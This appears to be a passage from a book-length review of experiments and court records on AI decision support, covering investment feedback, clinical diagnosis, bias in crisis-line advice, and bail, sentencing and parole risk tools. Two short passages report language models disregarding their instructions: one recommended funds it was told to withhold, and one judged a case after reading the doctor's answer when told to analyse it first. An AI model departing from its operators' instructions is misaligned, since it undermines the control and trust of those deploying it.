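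People can describe their own plan and ask an AI to criticize it, instead of choosing among options it has listed. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with direct recommendations. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, each managed a simulated portfolio of funds with both designs, which ran on the language model GPT-4o. In one, the AI recommended funds to buy or sell. In the other, participants wrote down what they intended to do and why, and the AI inserted comments into their text pointing out gaps and risks.

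Participants spent an average of 17.5 minutes on the task with the feedback design, about half of it writing their rationale, compared with 8.6 minutes with recommendations. They also examined more funds with feedback, about 20 against 13. Participants followed the AI's suggestions in 45% of their trades with recommendations, and departed from their own written plan in 23% of their trades with feedback. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that the feedback left more of the decision with the investor.

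There is no single correct portfolio, so the experiment cannot show which design made people more accurate. Both designs led people to spread their money more widely, feedback slightly more across countries and recommendations slightly more across industries. More people felt confident in their decision with recommendations (86% against 67%), but after seeing how their investments had performed, more were satisfied with decisions made with feedback (67% against 43%). Overall preferences split evenly. With only 21 participants, the researchers reported averages and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

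The researchers had instructed the language model not to recommend particular funds, but in a preliminary study it occasionally did so anyway. An organisation that wants a language model to withhold its conclusions therefore needs to check the model's output as well as instruct it. A screen with fixed fields, such as the two-column summary of Marsh's file, is easier to control, though it cannot respond to what a panel member is thinking.

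Some designers would rather state the answer and make the evidence easy to check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people saw claims with a language model's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then either used the AI's prediction or asked for more research. They used the prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. All the participants had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence protected them from wrong verdicts.

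The study does show that people will read evidence if it is close at hand. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in an earlier study that linked to outside sources, people clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. A written explanation made participants less thorough. Of those who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation.

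In early trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge the claims themselves, with no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked people to decide whether to use the AI's prediction, rather than to judge the claim themselves. There were only three of these early sessions, but they suggest that a stated verdict may have less influence on people who have both the time and the material to reach their own.

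Participants who read the evidence did not always judge it well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. If a parole system showed a precise figure on one side of Marsh's case and his sister's letter on the other, the panel might give the figure too much weight, even though the system had made no recommendation.

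## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were lay people, who had little besides the AI's output on which to base a decision. Doctors can check that output against their training, so a stated conclusion might be less dangerous to them, or less useful. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with their two displays for treating injured children, one that organised the patient's information and one that also gave a recommendation.

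The researchers recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma providers from six American health systems and analysed the answers of 34. Each participant judged 12 cases based on real children treated at one hospital. The researchers chose borderline cases, in which a statistical model gave no clear prediction of whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. An audio recording described the injury and the examination for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 more seconds to decide on both treatments.

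Participants had no AI in three cases. In three others, organised findings appeared on a display as the voice spoke. In the remaining six, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations once the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of the 12 recommendations it gave each participant wrong.

| Support | Right answers, settled while the voice was speaking | Right answers, settled afterwards | Odds ratio against no AI (95% confidence interval) |
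|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

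Only the display with recommendations did significantly better than no AI, but it did not do significantly better than the synthesis alone (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14). If doctors got a certain kind of case right 60% of the time with the synthesis, that interval would put them between 59% and 76% once they also saw a recommendation. The recommendation might have done nothing, or it might have prevented two in five of their remaining mistakes. The experiment is too small to tell which, so it does not show that evidence alone fails.

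The recommendation may also not have produced the whole improvement. Answers that participants settled on while the voice was speaking were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the synthesis cases, although the two displays were identical until the voice stopped. Part of that gap arises because the 64% figure excludes anyone who later corrected a mistake, but including the initial answers of participants who switched lowers it only to about 61%. Chance, or a difference between the cases, may explain the rest.

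Participants who had already answered rarely changed their minds. They switched in 15 of the 66 decisions where a right recommendation contradicted their wrong answer, and in two of the 31 where a wrong recommendation contradicted their right answer. In the accuracy condition, *s* was therefore about 0.23 and *w* about 0.06, so the advice did more good than harm, although two switches are too few for a reliable estimate. Counting switches also misses the harm in 26 decisions where the AI endorsed a participant's wrong answer and the participant kept it. When the recommendation was wrong, participants ended up right in 36 decisions and wrong in 34, and ran out of time in one.

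Neither display made people significantly faster or slower than they were without AI. In about a third of decisions in the recommendation cases, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

### What clinicians want from the software

In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 17 of 19 physicians wanted the system to recommend a treatment, and 15 wanted a probability. One doctor who saw a draft display with a risk label asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

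Participants' opinions split after they had used the system. Of the 35, 18 said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor found even a wrong recommendation useful because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found disagreement "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. Some worried that if they overrode the AI, colleagues would distrust them or lawyers would use the record against them. A surgical resident thought junior doctors might be afraid to contradict the AI, so the same recommendation could influence trainees more than consultants.

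Participants worried much less about the synthesis, which one described as "pretty objective". That confidence could be a problem, because the synthesis also emphasised some findings over others and did not show which findings were still missing. Doctors may therefore accept a misleading summary without question, even if they would dispute a recommendation.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that built software to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Clinicians in a Norwegian hospital were not satisfied when the developers tried to explain how the model worked. They came to trust it through a simple graph of the prediction that they could compare with their own assessment. For the nine infants in the test, the hospital let the team show the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further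 treatment. The case study covers three clinicians in one clinic and did not measure whether their decisions improved.

### An instruction or a flag

A recommendation's influence may depend partly on its wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

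Some participants received no AI advice. Others received advice from a language model that the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Participants knew they should call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent, so the flag implied the same action as the instruction.

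Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for those whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, if clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 51% of Black men. Non-experts showed much the same bias, so clinical experience did not visibly protect against it. With biased flags, clinicians' odds ratios were 1.12 for Black men and 0.79 for Muslim men, neither significantly different from 1.

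Flags had a different effect because people followed them less. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, whereas a biased flag had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87). But clinicians also followed unbiased flags less than unbiased instructions (odds ratios of 1.57 for flags and 2.74 for instructions). The experiment did not score decisions as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether the benefit of resisting bad advice outweighed the harm of ignoring good advice. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race outright may have put participants on their guard, and that a name or a photograph might have revealed bias even without the AI.

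The result complicates the lesson of *Diaz*, where a statement about most couriers seemed to have the same effect as the forbidden opinion. Daniel Marsh's parole panel might judge more independently after reading "flagged for risk of violence" than after reading "do not release", even though it could easily infer one from the other. But the difference may not last, because Adam and colleagues' participants saw only eight flags in one sitting, while some members of Louisiana's parole board came to treat a moderate risk label as a reason to refuse parole in every case.

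### More than one diagnosis on the screen

Software can also present evidence for two opposing conclusions at once. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, call their version "Judicial AI" because the system gives no verdict and the doctor judges between opposing explanations. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractured vertebrae in 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. They first recorded a diagnosis without help, then saw activation maps for the two opposing diagnoses. These maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model's classification.

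Cabitza and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, that experienced doctors improved significantly on complex cases, and that confidence also rose. Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because comparing two explanations demanded too much of them. Nobody in the experiment saw an ordinary recommendation, so the experiment cannot show that two explanations work better than one answer. Each doctor also looked at the same X-ray again before giving a second answer, so some of the improvement might have happened without the maps.

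*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a follow-up that makes the missing comparison. Medical students and clinicians judge five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two rival diagnoses. Some get both diagnoses from one system, while others see two systems each argue for its own. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025. They acknowledge that practice or tiredness could affect the comparison, because everyone sees the single recommendations first. They also ask participants whether the decisions felt like their own and whether they could defend them to a reviewer. Unlike accuracy scores, the answers bear on the argument from responsibility.

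A larger experiment gives less support to the idea that showing alternatives prevents over-reliance. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description.

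| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy against no AI | Gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

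Only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw five options gave the model's wrong first choice far more often than those who saw a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. If so, evaluative AI could have the same problem when it begins by narrowing the options.

The list was not a fair test of evidence-only output, though, because it ranked the diagnoses by likelihood, which still indicated a favourite, and did not give the evidence against each one. GPT-4's answers also differed between formats. In cases where its output was equally right or equally wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning lost its advantage, and radiologists scored 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. The list's poor overall result may therefore be due more to the model's worse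 first choices than to the format.

Whether a list of possible diagnoses helps may depend on what the doctor already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, such lists improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists, the reverse of the pattern with Judicial AI. A list can include a rare disease that a novice would never have considered, whereas judging between two opposed readings of an X-ray requires enough skill to see which is better.

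### Before or after the doctor's own answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the effect of delaying an AI's advice, with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other worked alone with ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system, which gave its own assessment and compared it with theirs. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

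Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who started with the AI scored 85%. The three-point difference was not significant. Its confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of starting with the AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

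GPT-4 alone scored 87%, higher than either group, though not significantly. When the AI is this accurate, a rule that weakens its influence will tend to lower scores. The trial included no deliberate errors, so it was much better at measuring how much a delay lowers scores than how much it protects against errors. It still doesn't support the idea that doctors lose nothing by answering first.

The delay also seems to have affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but judging by the transcripts, it did not always do so. A second opinion that starts from the doctor's mistake is not independent, and its agreement may reassure the doctor for no good reason. A hospital could avoid this by having the software record its answer before the doctor types anything.

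Other research on timing mostly fits the view that advice has less effect when it comes late. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, studies that made people decide before seeing a recommendation, including a 2022 medical imaging study by Fogliato and colleagues, found that people became less willing to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that suggestions improve diagnosis if they arrive before doctors form a hypothesis but do little afterwards.

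### Language models that give wrong advice

Early trials suggested that doctors relied on language models too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the 50 physicians did about equally well in both groups, with median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Perhaps the physicians with access gained so little because they did not know how to question the model.

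To measure the opposite error, researchers have to plant mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for such a trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

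Physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% when three of the six cases had planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Showing a conclusion only on request therefore gives little protection if most people request it.

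This trial had no group without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice might still have done as well as they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below it. The effect also depends on how often the advice is wrong. A 28-point loss on half of the cases lowers the average by 14 points, but if the model were wrong in one case in ten, the average loss compared with flawless advice would be 2.8 points. Doctors could easily gain more than that from the other nine cases.

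Studies conflict on whether experience protects doctors from wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. That result seems to conflict with the trial in Pakistan and with *Augmentation or erosion*, in which very experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy when given wrong suggestions. Differences in the tasks and the kinds of planted error could explain the conflict, since doctors are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if it is plausible than if it is absurd.

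Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports an exception, a trial in real clinics. A classifier could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, but it could also mean that the chatbot had little influence on their decisions.

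The trials with planted errors show that a wrong verdict harms decisions. None of them gave another group the same model's evidence without its conclusion, so they do not show whether withholding the verdict would prevent the harm. A model that predicts the wrong disease may also highlight misleading symptoms, as happened with the "deceptive evidence" about house prices.

### Time pressure, ground truth and patients' preferences

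Time pressure makes a recommendation more useful, but it also makes a wrong one harder to resist. Mastrianni and colleagues review several experiments with lay people. In one by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before making their own decision. In another, by Rastogi and colleagues, people who saw a wrong prediction at the start were better at moving away from it when they had more time. A trauma team can't spend several minutes weighing evidence on a screen, so withholding a good recommendation may hinder it more than it would hinder a parole panel with a whole day for a hearing.

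But in an emergency the software often can't give a good recommendation in time. In about half of the decisions in the trauma experiment, participants chose their first answer before hearing the findings of the physical examination. A recommendation given then would have been based on the same incomplete information, and one given after the findings would have come too late for many of the decisions. Requiring trauma doctors to decide before they see a recommendation would change little, because many already do. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could tell the team how long a missing scan would take and how likely it is to change the recommendation.

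If doctors eventually learn the right answer, a hospital can test whether it helps for the AI to state a conclusion. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence when a child is one or two years old, so the Norwegian team could compare early predictions, made with and without the AI, against the later diagnoses. If the AI's recommendations made those predictions more accurate, limiting it to evidence would need some other justification.

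Trauma care has a less certain standard for a correct decision. Mastrianni and colleagues counted neurosurgery as necessary if the child had actually received it, so a "right" answer meant agreeing with the surgeons who treated that child. For transfusions, two physicians reviewed the records, and the researchers dropped four potential cases on which the physicians disagreed. Dropping them made scoring possible but removed some of the cases where a confident recommendation would be hardest to justify. A parole board has even less to check its decisions against, so over-reliance on AI could go unnoticed there for years. That strengthens the case for caution, but it also makes it hard for the board to find out whether limiting the AI to evidence has improved its decisions.

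The right treatment also depends on what the patient values, as in Holm's example of Hannah. Suppose a treatment helps people who have a disease and harms people who do not. It is worth having when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Here p is the probability that the patient has the disease. Rearranging gives the probability above which treatment is worthwhile:

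p > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Two singers might each have a 30% chance of throat cancer and the option of an operation that could damage the voice. One has retired and considers an unnecessary operation a quarter as bad as a necessary one is good. The operation is therefore worthwhile for her if her chance of cancer is above 20%, so she should have it. The other still performs for a living and considers the harm as great as the benefit, which raises her threshold to 50%, so she should wait for more tests. Software that recommended surgery to both would be wrong about the second singer, even though it had estimated both risks correctly.

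The experiments with clinicians can't detect this kind of mistake, because they mark a decision as right or wrong without asking what the patient wants. One surgeon in the trauma study raised this problem, objecting that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". For choices like the singers', a limit that allows a diagnosis or a probability but no treatment recommendation would protect the patient's wishes, which accuracy scores leave out. The limit would matter less for a child who is bleeding to death, because the team may have no time to ask and nearly every family would want the transfusion, though some refuse blood on religious grounds.

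In the survey in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, people trusted clinicians more than any other source of treatment recommendations, and many preferred clinicians supported by explainable, rule-based tools. A doctor could satisfy that preference whether or not the tool shows a recommendation, as long as the advice to the patient reflects the doctor's own judgment.

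## Records of risk tools used in bail, sentencing and parole

Court officials use risk tools to make decisions about real people, whereas most of the clinicians in these experiments knew that no patient would suffer if they followed bad advice. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Court and parole records are harder to interpret than experiments, because lawmakers often introduce a score, a recommendation and other reforms together, and because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

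### A recommendation added to an existing score

In June 2011 Kentucky began giving its bail judges a recommendation without changing the risk score behind it, so the effect of the recommendation can be separated from that of the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates them using about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

Before the law changed, a court officer interviewed each arrested person, added up points for things such as past convictions and missed court dates, and phoned a judge. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but did not give the number of points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the person had to put up money to leave jail. The new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made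 no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

A defendant with 13 points and a defendant with 14 are almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 came with a recommendation. People just below the line were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than people just above it. The recommendation cannot explain that whole gap, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and because people just below the line were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both of those differences existed before the law changed, when the gap was 6.5 points. Albright therefore subtracted the earlier gap from the later one:

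effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

Only 16% of people with 14 points got release without money bail, so 6.2 points amounts to an increase of about 40%.

That figure may be slightly too high. Officers did not have to mention the risk level before the new law, so some judges may have started hearing it at the same time as the recommendation. Albright estimated how often this happened from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% could lower the estimated effect of the recommendation to 4.6 points, which would still be an increase of about 30%.

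The data cover less than three months before the law changed, so estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points, so judges could see without a tool that they were low-risk. The share of this group released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The recommendation also included a policy choice that was not part of the score. It covered about 90% of defendants, although judges had previously waived money bail for only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing, and that a cut-off of 2 would have made the recommendation stricter than their existing practice. The policy choice was a value judgment, which Kentucky's legislature made openly, by statute. The 10% threshold in the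 case of Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner, involved the same kind of judgment.

More lenient bail orders do not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The jail population would hardly change if judges mostly dropped money bail for people who would have paid it and been released anyway.

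### Who takes the blame for a release

Albright's explanation for the effect is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody can. In Albright's model, a judge therefore demands money bail when:

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that bail leads to detention × cost of detaining

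Suppose a judge thinks a released defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, which would bring the judge 10 units of blame. The expected blame from release is 2 units. Setting bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a downside of 3 units. The expected downside of bail is 1.5 units, less than the expected blame from release, so the judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to the law if something goes wrong, so the blame falls to 7 units. The expected blame is then 1.4 units, and the judge releases the defendant even though the estimated risk is still 20%.

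A recommendation that only conveyed information should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level, so information alone does not explain the results. The results don't isolate blame as the explanation either. Judges may have complied because the advice came from a statute, or because overriding it required them to give a reason, even a brief one. Albright's current abstract describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would also include the effort of giving a reason.

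Elections provide separate evidence for the role of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges in competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. The tool's information about risk does not easily explain this pattern, though judges facing an election might detain more high-risk people even without a recommendation. Albright also mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

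If blame matters this much, withholding a recommendation favours refusing release. An official who releases someone without official advice takes all the blame if the decision is wrong, while one who refuses release takes almost none. Marsh's panel would then have a reason to keep him in prison that is unrelated to his file. The Parole Board in England and Wales similarly warned the High Court that it might release fewer people under the ban on recommendations.

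A 2024 study by David Hausman, described by Albright, provides a rough test of whether release recommendations affect officials' decisions. It found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed these recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may have caused only part of the fall. Fear of blame makes a recommendation to release useful to a cautious official, but it also makes a recommendation to detain dangerous, because the official then has one more reason not to risk releasing someone.

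### Two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in real bail hearings. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judicial officer received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout gave the risk scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

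The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed each case for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group went on to new criminal activity, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

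Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of people, so even a perfect forecast could have improved few outcomes.

*Triage Score*, by Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), analyses a similar trial that the same group of researchers ran in four Utah counties. Utah judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or input from either side's lawyers. The file contained the charges, a police officer's account of the arrest and, in half of the cases, the assessment. Judges in the two trials disagreed with the tool in opposite ways. The percentages in this table are calculated from the case counts for Dane County in *Does AI help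 humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), and from the breakdown of the Utah cases.

| Court | Tool recommended release without bail, judge required money | Tool recommended against it, judge released without bail |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, no printout | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, with printout | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, no assessment | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, with assessment | 72% | 16% |

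Dane County's judicial officers were usually more lenient than the tool, while Utah's judges were much harsher. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each place converts them into recommendations by its own rules. A high override rate may therefore mean that judges and local officials wanted different levels of strictness. It doesn't show that judges ignored the tool, or that either the judges or the tool assessed risk badly.

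The rows without a printout also show that agreement alone is a poor measure of influence. Dane County's judicial officers agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 70% of the cases where they never saw it and about 75% of the cases where they did. In Utah the figures were about 42% and 48%. The tool raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places, but without a comparison group, someone might conclude from the 75% that Dane County let the tool decide bail and from the 48% that Utah's judges ignored it.

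Neither trial shows whether a recommendation has more effect than a score, because the printout always contained both. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the tool's development, also funded the research, but the results did not flatter the tool.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

When a judge sets cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see. It affects any attempt to say whether a judge or a tool was right.

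In Utah, the researchers looked at cases where judges had no assessment and the tool would have released the defendant. Of the people the judges released, 9.8% were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Several explanations fit these figures. The judges may have noticed something worrying that the tool missed, or cash bail may have made people more likely to offend, for example by causing them to lose their jobs. The 14.0% could also understate the danger, since people cannot be rearrested while they are in jail.

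Randomisation helps because it makes the groups alike. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, a judge's errors are:

errors = signature bonds followed by a new offence + cash bail for people who would not have offended with a signature bond

Nobody can count the people in the last term. But about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble if everyone had received a signature bond. Each extra person who gets a signature bond and commits no offence is therefore one fewer person with unnecessary cash bail. This makes it possible to calculate the change in errors without knowing the total:

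change in errors = change in signature bonds followed by a new offence − change in signature bonds followed by none

Imai and colleagues' first-year data from Dane County contain all the necessary counts:

| | No printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
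| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The share of bonds followed by an offence fell by 1.1 percentage points and the share followed by no offence rose by 0.7, which amounts to about 1.8 fewer errors per 100 cases. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this approach and also applied it to missed court dates and violent offences. They found that the printout did not significantly improve the decisions.

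The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. In Dane County the lawyers saw it too, so a defence lawyer could have warned a client about a high score, and the warning could have changed the client's behaviour regardless of what the judge decided.

Imai and colleagues argue in the Utah paper that risk scores answer the wrong question in any case. A score estimates what a person would do if released, whereas a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. They sort defendants into four types:

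- "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested whatever the judge decided.
- "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only if released without bail.
- "Backlash" defendants would be rearrested only if the judge set bail.
- "Hopeless" defendants would be rearrested either way.

A risk score gives defendants the same high rating whether or not bail could prevent the predicted outcome. The same problem arises for Marsh. Keeping him in prison stops him from robbing anyone outside, but his sentence ends in six years whatever the panel decides. An 18% risk of violence within two years of release does not show whether six more years inside would make him less dangerous, or more dangerous because he had lost the home with his sister.

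### When officials overrule the tool

An override is worthwhile if the official has relevant information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to test this in bail cases despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% presumably had useful information, so a rule against all overrides would prevent good decisions as well as bad ones.

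Evidence from Dane County supports the opposite conclusion. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated how the tool would have performed if it had made the decisions alone, using upper and lower limits for the outcomes nobody saw. It would have made significantly more errors than the judicial officers on missed court dates and violent offences, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. Replacing the judicial officers with a large language model also made the classifications worse.

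These results can both be right, because they come from different studies that measured success differently. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while only about 6% of people had a new violent offence on record. If each unnecessary recommendation of cash bail counts as one error, a tool that strict will score badly on violence however well it ranks people by risk. The same scores could have done better with a more lenient cut-off, so the comparison is partly a test of the cut-off officials chose.

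Judges may also have aims that the tool ignores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated Virginia's use of risk assessments in felony sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the assessments, but they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had other objectives. For instance, a judge might give a teenager a shorter sentence because of his age, even though young people reoffend more. An evaluator who counted only reoffending would call this a mistake, even if the judge considered it just.

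Virginia's risk tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. A short experiment would have missed that decline, which is a reason to be cautious about the laboratory results too. If a tool's influence fades as people get used to it, its recommendations may do less harm and less good than they appear to in the first months.

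### Colorado's advisory guideline

Colorado's parole board uses an instrument that places a prisoner in a decision matrix and makes an advisory recommendation of either release or deferral, which means keeping the prisoner in prison until a later review. The State of Colorado's report on decisions in the 2023 fiscal year breaks down the board's agreement with these recommendations by matrix position and type of decision, and covers the reasons for departures. It separately analyses the cases that bypassed the instrument.

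Separating departures by direction matters because a single agreement rate can hide the fact that a board overrides the instrument mostly in one direction. Suppose an instrument recommends release for 60 prisoners and deferral for 40, and the board defers 24 of the 60 and releases two of the 40. The board has agreed with the instrument in 74 of 100 cases, but it has rejected 40% of the recommendations to release and only 5% of those to defer.

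Even the separate rates don't show how much the recommendation influenced the board. In Dane County, officials who had not seen the printout provided a baseline, but Colorado's rates come with no comparison group of cases the board decided without seeing the recommendation. Recorded reasons help a little, since they may show whether members are correcting for something the instrument left out or weighing public safety differently. But members may give the reason that is easiest to defend instead of the real one.

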